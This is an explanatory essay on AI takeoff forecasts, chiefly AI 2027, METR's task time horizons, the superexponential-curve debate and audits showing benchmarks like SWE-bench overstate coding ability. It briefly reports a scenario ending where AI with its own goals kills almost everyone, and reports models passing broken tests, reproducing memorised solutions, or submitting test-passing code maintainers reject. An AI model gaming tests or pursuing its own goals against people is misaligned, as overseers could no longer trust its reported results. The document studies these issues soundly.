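# How AI takeoff forecasts explain sudden jumps in capability, and what benchmarks, measured speed-ups and adoption show

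## What takeoff forecasts claim and what counts as a jump

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to ability far beyond any human's. Forecasters disagree about whether a takeoff will happen and how long it would take. In current usage, a fast takeoff lasts from some months to a few years. The case for a fast takeoff starts from the premise that AI research is intellectual work. AI that could do this work would help develop better AI faster, and the better AI would then do the work even better.

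Much of the recent argument centres on *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario with dated events and several accompanying quantitative models. The lead author, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

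*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company a few months ahead of its rivals. Early in 2026 OpenBrain is already using its models on its own research, and its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. By March 2027 the company is running 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which the scenario equates with 50,000 copies of the best human programmer working at thirty times normal speed. The human engineers stay on because Agent-3 is still weak at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them. OpenBrain then trains its models on research problems until they have that skill too, and by the end of the year its AI exceeds all humans at every cognitive task. In one of the story's two endings, the company races on and AI with goals of its own kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows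 down for a few months and ends up with AI that does what it should.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines four milestones and estimates the time between them.

| Milestone | Short definition | Date in the story | Median forecast if the first milestone comes in March 2027 (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Does the coding work of the best AI-company engineer, much faster and in many copies | March 2027 | Assumed |
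| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, faster and in many copies | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Is vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

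The full definitions are stricter than the names suggest. A company has an SC if it can use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best coder. An SAR meets the same conditions for the entire research job. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the SIAR on a logarithmic scale of skill, where the step up from an SAR is twice as large as the step from the company's median researcher to its best. If the best researcher is worth four median ones, an SIAR is worth sixteen of the best. ASI is defined similarly for every cognitive task, using the best and the median professional in each field.

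The story reaches ASI in December 2027, four months before the median date of April 2028 in its authors' own calculation. That calculation takes the SC's arrival as given, and its 80% interval for ASI extends past 2100. In a December 2025 disclaimer, Kokotajlo and Lifland added that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

The year 2027 was the authors' mode, the single most likely year, and not their median. When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the median falls after the mode. Suppose someone gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and spreads the remaining 45% over the following decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the halfway point falls in 2029. In AXRP's 2026 podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that the scenario's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024, and that this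 median had moved later by the time of publication. Lifland's own median for broadly superhuman AI was then about 2031. The group has since moved its dates both earlier and later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for a related coding milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### The debate before AI 2027

The core of the argument dates from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design machines better than itself. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this idea in a long exchange of blog posts. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might improve itself past everyone else in a short time, while Hanson expected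 progress to build up gradually across many firms. Yudkowsky later framed the question in terms of growth rates, asking what return a mind gets when it reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), though Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Tom Davidson quantified the process in his compute-centred model of 2023, in which each additional unit of research effort improves software by less than the one before. Lifland says his group's newer model also follows this pattern. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the argument to a large audience in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He extended trends in computing power and algorithms to human-level AI by about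 2027, and expected automated researchers to then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

The meanings of "slow" and "fast" have shifted. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" only if it took minutes to days, and "moderate" if it took months or years. The takeoff in *AI 2027* would be moderate by that definition. Christiano instead called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, though even that would be the most abrupt economic change in history.

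### Three meanings of a jump

Much of the disagreement about "sudden jumps" arises because people use the term for three different things. These are easy to tell apart using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that the ECI is currently rising by 15 points a year.

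A jump may be a *break from the previous trend*. Suppose a new training method produces a model 15 points above the trend line, and progress then continues at 15 points a year. Capability is then one year ahead of the old trend, and that lead neither grows nor shrinks.

A jump may also be a *faster trend*. If growth goes from 15 points a year to 30, no single release has to look remarkable, but the index will be 15 points above the old trend line after one year and 45 points above it after three. METR, an AI safety research organisation, describes a recent case in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown since October 2025 at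 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Finally, people speak of a jump when *steady progress crosses a threshold of usefulness*. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can substitute perfectly for human labour and its output triples every year. Human output stays at 100, while AI output starts at 1.2 and rises to 3.7, 11, 33, 100 and 300 over the next five years. The whole economy grows by about 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100% in those years. Someone watching only the economy would see almost nothing for two years and an upheaval in the fifth, even though AI output grew at a constant rate. The example falls almost exactly on the border of Christiano's test, since total output grows by a factor of 1.98 in the four years before it doubles in one. Rounding could determine whether a curve this close to the border counts as slow or fast, which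 is some reason not to use economic growth as the measure of a takeoff.

Distinguishing a single step up from a steeper trend takes more data than one might hope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single step up, at the model Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace. When he includes the company's unreleased models, however, he thinks the trend itself has steepened. The distinction matters for forecasting because a steeper trend is much more informative about next year's progress than a single step is.

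*AI 2027* contains all three kinds of jump. It mostly extrapolates straight lines through the end of 2026. In March 2027 it adds some hypothetical training breakthroughs, and AI coding ability crosses the threshold at which OpenBrain can automate coding. But the later dates depend mainly on a trend that keeps accelerating because each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. The authors consider this part much less predictable, and think the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

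### Compute and software

Developers can improve AI by using more computing power or by using it better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ operations, and the fictional Agent-1 in *AI 2027* takes 4×10²⁷, two hundred times as many. Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods, and in most accounts in data, that produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current progress to it.

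Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If a company trains its new model with ten times the computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute grows thirtyfold. Forecasters usually work with its logarithm, so that equal multiplications count as equal steps. The AI Futures Project treats the ECI as a linear function of that logarithm. On this view, a steady rise of 15 points a year means that effective compute grows by the same large factor every year.

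The product is more convenient than it is rigorous, because researchers can measure how much more efficient a method has become only after choosing a measure of ability on which the old and new models count as equal. The AI Futures Project now calls the idea of training compute as one number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

Forecasters of a fast takeoff focus on software because its feedback loop is short. A better chip has to be designed, manufactured and installed before anyone can train on it, whereas a company can use a better algorithm on the chips it already owns. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore held training compute fixed in their takeoff calculation and estimated how far better software alone could go. This makes the forecast conservative in one respect, since real companies would keep buying chips. But it was too generous in leaving out the time it takes to retrain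 a model before a better algorithm improves its abilities. The group's newer model includes this delay, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

Software efficiency also has a limit, however fast research becomes. *AI 2027* gives an example in which human researchers have been halving the cost of training a GPT-4-class model every year, and AI suddenly makes algorithmic research a hundred times faster. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days. But if only five to ten halvings remain before the methods reach their limits, the rapid gains would end after 18 to 37 days, with training between 32 and about 1,000 times cheaper.

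### The chain of reasoning

A forecaster who predicts superintelligence within about a year of automated coding has to show that existing trends lead to automated coding, that automated coding speeds up research, that faster research leads to still faster research, and that ability at research carries over to everything else. Sceptics most often reply that benchmarks overstate what AI can do, that AI is in a hype cycle (a wave of inflated expectations that ends in disappointment), or that organisations are adopting it slowly. These are serious objections, but each addresses only some of these steps.

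The doubt about benchmarks applies most to the step from trends to automated coding. The forecast relies heavily on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If models do much better on tidy test tasks than on the untidy work of a real company, a superhuman coder is further away than the trend suggests. The hype argument also applies here, because the trends depend on fast-growing spending on chips and researchers. Lifland himself expects that growth to slow within a few years unless AI has automated a good deal of work by then. A collapse in investors' confidence would make it slow sooner.

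Benchmarks matter less at the next step in the argument, because even a flawless programmer has to wait for experiments to run. In the scenario, Agent-3's vast coding workforce makes algorithmic progress only about four times faster. This step depends on how large the speed-up would really be, which the authors estimated partly from surveys of AI researchers. Skeptics have a fair point about these surveys, since people inside a boom may overrate its products.

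None of the three popular objections bears much on the claim that faster research feeds on itself. The dispute over that claim is technical and concerns diminishing returns, and whether AI gets better at research faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. This link is probably the most important for the speed of a takeoff and the least discussed in public. It is also related to the first link. Lifland points out that if coding automation arrives soon, it must have taken relatively little compute and algorithmic progress, which makes it more likely that the next milestones will also take little. Multiplying separate probabilities for the links, as if they were independent, would therefore make the whole chain look less likely than it is.

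The step from AI research to every other cognitive task has the weakest support. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that human researchers without AI help would need 95 years to get from a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) to artificial superintelligence (ASI), with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million years. An interval that wide suggests that nobody knows how long this step would take. High benchmark scores in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, are also weak evidence about ability in law or management.

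Slow adoption is the objection with the most evidence in everyday life, but it affects the chain least. The takeoff in *AI 2027* happens inside one company, where the users who matter are its own researchers, so it could happen even if hospitals and banks kept ignoring the technology. The scenario itself includes slow adoption. Its AI agents struggle to get widespread use in 2025, and late in 2026 the US Department of Defense is still integrating OpenBrain's systems slowly because of procurement rules. Slow adoption could still hold back a takeoff, because sales to ordinary customers help pay for the chips and some skills may only come from data that AI gathers by doing real jobs.

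## From task-length trends to a superhuman coder

The forecast of a superhuman coder by 2027 starts from one series of measurements. On most benchmarks, early models score close to zero and later ones close to full marks, which makes it hard to compare models released five years apart. METR wanted a scale that would work for both GPT-2 and the models of 2025, so it measured tasks by how long they take humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, and used 50% as the standard rate.

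### How METR measures a time horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six, such as picking the shell script from four file names, take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The rest take from a minute to 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes 8 hours. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean time of its successful attempts. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

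Kwa and colleagues then ran each AI model about eight times on every task, scored each run as a success or a failure, and fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results. The curve gives the probability *p* that the model completes a task that takes a human time *t*:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, t/h equals 1 and *p* is one half, whatever the steepness. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and completes 80% of twelve-minute tasks. The same curve then gives it a 20% chance on five-hour tasks. This fivefold gap between the 80% and 50% horizons is fairly typical, since METR found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The hour in "a one-hour horizon" is the time a human would need to do the task, and the model usually finishes much sooner.

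GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Across the models, horizons grew roughly exponentially with release date, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues trust this growth rate more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every horizon together. The growth rate also affects a forecast far more. Starting from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1, they calculated that the trend would reach tasks of one working month (167 hours) 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

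Models released since 2024 have improved faster than the long-run trend, but how much faster depends partly on the tasks used to measure them. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new suite, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which would explain some of the change.

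### Why the suite no longer measures the strongest models

Estimating a model's 50% point, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, requires tasks that it fails about half the time. The longest tasks in the suite take a human about 30 hours, and as models complete more of the long ones, few failures remain for estimating the upper end of the curve. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% point at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa, in a note for METR on the method's limits (2026), reports having no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

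In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable. In October, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the series, with Mythos as its last point, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

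Longer tasks would help, but each one occupies several professionals for days or weeks, and realistic long projects often need a person to grade them. A statistician who works with METR estimated in early 2026 that only about five of the thirty longest existing tasks had measured human times, and Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all the task lengths are experts' estimates. Kwa relays a colleague's warning that if METR has systematically misjudged the length of the long tasks, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. METR (2026) also found in March that a penalty term in its curve-fitting code had made all the curves slightly too shallow, which had raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

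Nguyen and Fithian also questioned whether equal multiplications of the horizon represent equal gains in ability. They estimated how hard each task is for AI from the models' successes and failures, and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. But nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily for tasks longer than 30 hours or has another flat or steep stretch, and the forecast in *AI 2027* depends on tasks that take humans months or years.

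### Extending the trend

In *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used METR's trend to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. (Nikola Jurkovic is also an author of METR's paper.) They estimated how long a horizon such a system would need and when the trend would reach it. They ran the calculation many times in a simulation, drawing most of the quantities from wide ranges.

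| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the start | 15 minutes, no range | Same |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Same |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 working years) |
| Chance that doublings get faster / stay steady / get slower | 45% / 45% / 10% | 40% / 50% / 10% |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Same |
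| Lead of internal over public models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Same |

The 15-minute figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from METR. The doubling time is a compromise between about seven months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024, and it has matched later data well. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) estimated 4.3 months from the enlarged suite, with a 95% credible interval from 3.7 to 5.1.

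There is much less evidence for the required horizon. Lifland thought that on real work, timed against the best engineers, a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months. METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its human testers are slower than the best engineers, so Lifland raised the requirement to ten years on METR's scale. It isn't clear what such a long horizon means. Kwa points out that METR's tasks are all self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to do a person's job alone, or only with the usual feedback from a manager, and METR's suite has no tasks that would show which.

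Getting from 15 minutes to 1.5 working months takes ten doublings, and getting to ten working years takes a little over sixteen. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, that is 45 and 73 months. Counted from March 2025, the trend meets Jurkovic's requirement at the end of 2028 and Lifland's in the spring of 2031. Yet both forecasters got a median of 2027 from this method. Much of the difference comes from assuming that AI would speed up research on its own successors and that the doublings might get shorter even without such help.

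### When each doubling takes less time than the last

Growth is exponential if every doubling takes the same time, and superexponential if the doublings get shorter. Lifland and Jurkovic modelled the superexponential case by making each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the one after that 3.65, and so on. The time for *n* doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

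4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

Because 0.9ⁿ never reaches zero, the sum stays below 45 months, or ten times the length of the first doubling, however many doublings follow.

| 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months at a steady pace | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 9 | 8.6 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 1.5 working months | 10 | 45 | 29.3 |
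| 10 working years | 16.3 | 73 | 36.9 |
| About 130 working years | 20 | 90 | 39.5 |
| About 134,000 working years | 30 | 135 | 43.1 |
| Infinite | No finite number | Never | 45 |

Rearranging the sum gives the horizon after *t* months:

horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

The exponent, the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 0.9, is negative, so the result grows without limit as *t* approaches 45 and the bracket shrinks towards zero. At 45 months, in December 2028, the formula divides by zero. In general, the number of months until the curve reaches infinity is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each successive doubling time shrinks. If doubling times shrank by 5%, it would take 90 months, and if they shrank by 15%, it would take 30 months.

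Kwa and colleagues note that an AI would have an infinite horizon by definition if it could do every task a human expert can, with at least the chosen success rate, because no task would be too long for it. Such an AI could still be far from all-powerful. If one ever arrives, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. But this doesn't establish when the faster growth begins or how sharply the trend bends, and a hyperbola, another curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, fitted METR's data up to 2025 poorly.

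Early results could hardly have shown whether the trend was steady or accelerating. After 18 months, in September 2026, the steady trend gives a horizon of 4 hours and the accelerating one about 7 hours. That gap is within METR's usual error, which Kwa puts at about a factor of two in either direction, and more for recent models. By the time the two curves were that far apart, METR's suite could no longer measure the strongest models reliably.

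### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic's other method starts from five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems such as writing a script to train a model. The median human score is 0.12 after two hours of work and 0.66 after eight, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about 0.6 by making several attempts and keeping the best. They counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, a score that would beat about 95% of human attempts. They fitted a logistic curve to the record scores, assuming a ceiling of about 2, and it reached 1.5 in 2026.

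An AI can saturate RE-Bench by solving only well-defined problems with small codebases and automatic scoring. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore listed how these problems differ from the work of an AI company, and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace it would take to overcome each difference. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
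|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a human about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests or other feedback provided | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

These medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The median of the total is higher than the sum of the medians because the estimates have long upper tails. The simulation then shortened the calendar time to account for AI's help with research. The resulting median dates were 2028, 2027 and 2032, respectively.

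This method has the advantage of accounting for the messiness of real work and identifying where the difficulties lie. But Lifland and Jurkovic say they had better data for only two of the gaps, the task-length gap and the cost-and-speed gap. Lifland and FutureSearch differ by little more than a month on those two combined, and almost all of their disagreement comes from the other five, where they differ by 31 months. The method also depends on the trend extension more than it appears to, because task length, the largest gap in both forecasts, again depends on a required horizon and a doubling time.

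### The critique of June 2025 and what remains of it

The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. After reading the forecast's roughly 300 lines of code, titotal objected more to the model's structure, above all the superexponential curve, than to the individual estimates.

The authors had given several reasons for that curve. One was that companies now release models sooner after training than they used to. titotal showed that this counts against the curve, because if the delay has been shrinking, public release dates make progress look faster than it was. Lifland agreed to drop the argument. Another reason was the recent speed-up in METR's data, but a single switch to a faster exponential would fit that just as well. METR had suggested that training models to act as agents might have given a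 one-time boost.

The more interesting argument is that long tasks differ less from one another than short ones do. Someone who can manage a one-month project may need few new skills for a two-month project, whereas going from one day to two may require more. Under the 10% rule, the doubling from one month to two takes about 60% as long as the doubling from one day to two. titotal doubted that the argument holds even for people, and thought it less likely still to hold for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. A later analysis by Nguyen and Fithian gives the argument little support. They found that above 30 minutes, difficulty rises about equally with each doubling of human time. Their data stop at 30 hours, though, and Lifland replied that the argument becomes much stronger at longer horizons.

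titotal's most striking objection concerns the starting point. The date at which the curve reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the rate of shrinkage, so the current ability of AI hardly affects the result. Suppose Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon had been 15 nanoseconds, sixty billion times shorter than METR measured. On the steady trend, Lifland's ten-year requirement would then take about 20 years to reach. On the accelerating trend it would take 45 months, only eight months longer than from 15 minutes. A Reddit user tried this in the full simulation. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

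A fair answer to this objection is that anyone who believes doublings get easier as tasks get longer would expect the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds to take longer than 4.5 months. The test therefore breaks the link between task length and pace that the curve is supposed to represent. But the objection still shows that the measured horizon has little effect on the forecast date once growth is superexponential. The required horizon has little effect either. Lifland's range for it, from one month to 1,200 years, covers more than five years of calendar time on the steady trend but only about 13 months on the accelerating one. The accelerating curve thus hides most of the uncertainty about what a superhuman coder needs, and the date depends instead on the doubling time and the rate at which it shrinks. The original model included no range for that rate.

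titotal also found places where the write-up did not match the code. The "exponential" case still grew superexponentially once the simulation added AI's help with research. The authors had also adjusted the dates for saturating RE-Bench by judgement, while the text gave the impression that they came from the fitted curve. They accepted both points, and also admitted that a graph they had circulated on social media was not typical of the model's runs. They paid titotal a $500 bounty. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a further error in how the code calculated AI's help with research. Halfway to a superhuman coder, in their example, research should have been going 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. This had moved the median date about nine months too early.

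Correcting such errors does not settle which curve to use. titotal argued that many equations grow faster than exponentially, so a forecaster has to defend the one chosen. The 10% rule is hard to defend from the historical record. Run backwards from March 2025, it implies that earlier doublings took 5 months, 5.6 months, 6.2 months and so on. GPT-2's 80% horizon was roughly eleven doublings below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes. Those doublings would take about eight years on this curve, but the two models came out six years apart. The curve can be right only if the acceleration began recently or still lies ahead, and Lifland's revised model did allow for a delayed start.

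In early 2026, Moss statistically compared four curves: a steady exponential, two that accelerate and one that levels off. All four fitted METR's newer data about equally well. At 50% reliability, the steady trend reaches one-month tasks in September 2028, and the accelerating curves reach them in November 2027 and January 2028. The dates are further apart for 125-year tasks, at July 2032 for the steady trend and December 2029 and June 2030 for the accelerating curves. The curve that levels off almost never reaches even one month. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, like the one in *AI 2027*, but could not estimate that date from the data. A commenter from METR replied that the long record since 2019 probably favours a straight line or a slight upward bend. When Moss added the older models, the four curves still fitted about equally well.

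The forecasters conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. They defended the forecast as a whole by arguing that the data needed to test every part of it do not exist, so anyone who wants to include all the important factors has to rely partly on judgement. They considered theirs the least bad model available and invited critics to build a better one. That is a good reason to publish a model, but because this one relies on judgement, its dates are a careful statement of what the forecasters believe, and a reader who does not share their intuitions about the curve has little independent reason to accept them.

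The critique does not rule out an early date. Ten doublings at METR's 89-day pace take less than two and a half years, so a steady trend at that pace would meet Jurkovic's requirement in August 2027 and Lifland's in early 2029, without superexponential growth. The pace might not last, and it comes from 50% horizons, whereas the forecast uses 80%. The forecasters estimated that someone who ruled out superexponential growth, apart from AI's help with research, should still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%.

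Lifland had begun revising the model before titotal published. His May 2025 update used a range for the rate of shrinkage and moved his median from 2027 to 2029 in the trend extension method, and from 2028 to 2030 in the benchmarks and gaps method. The two versions still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at roughly 25% to 40%. The AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a new model in December 2025, but it also depends on an assumption about how quickly the doublings get easier. According to Kwa, changing this one number can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

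## Whether benchmark scores overstate what AI can do

A gap between test scores and ordinary work pushes back forecast dates, and by more if the gap grows. Suppose a model can handle test tasks that take four hours but only half an hour of real work. If this eightfold gap stays the same as models improve, they will reach each milestone in real work a fixed number of months after they reach it on tests. If the gap grows, models are improving more slowly at real work than on tests, and a forecast based on test scores becomes less accurate the further ahead it extends.

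### Faulty tests and memorised answers

From 2024 until early 2026, AI companies usually reported their progress in programming on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the code from before a human fixed it. It passes if its own fix satisfies tests it cannot see. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the record rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, investigated whether the models or the problems had caused the slowdown.

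OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Most of the faults make scores too low. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require details that the description doesn't mention. For example, one set of tests requires a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description doesn't ask for. For example, one problem's description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three.

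The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems in the audit. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solved everything except those would score about 84%. The record of 80.9% was already close to that, which probably explains much of the slowdown.

Memorised answers, by contrast, raise scores. The problems and their solutions are public, and AI companies train on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem, and each of the three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem when given only its ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning used knowledge of a later version of the software to identify an unstated parameter that the tests required. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about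 as much as the record had risen in six months. If all 31 solutions came from memory, the effect would be about as large as that rise, but OpenAI does not report how many did.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. The top score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. Even by OpenAI's lower count, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so a model scoring 80.3% must be passing some broken ones. In 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers judged the main fault to be tests that an incomplete fix could pass. Some models had also copied solutions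 from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

Testing models on new, unpublished tasks is one way to estimate how much familiarity with a benchmark raises their scores. Mercor, which supplies expert-written tasks to AI developers, added its own tasks to GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. Claude Opus 5 scores 85.6% on the public tasks and 62.9% on the extended set. Claude Fable 5 drops less, from 78.6% to 65.3%, and moves from last to first among the five leading models Mercor compared. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are unreliable, and its tasks may be harder, although greater difficulty alone would not obviously change the models' ranking.

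### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

METR's time horizons do not depend on either of these programming benchmarks, but METR also scores most tasks automatically. Even a faultless automatic test can miss much of what programmers want from code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. These tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. Claude passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged none of them ready to use.

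All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests for the new code. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the main function wrong. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each one, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken. The model had therefore done much useful work, but a strict reviewer would have rejected every submission.

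METR followed this with a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of those. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68%, so 34% approval would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

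The maintainers often objected to code quality, but they also found changes that broke something else or did not fix the problem. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of these problems, so the gap may not reflect a lasting limit on ability.

METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons. The models are listed in order of release, and the ratios are approximate because METR gives rounded minutes.

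| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 7 |

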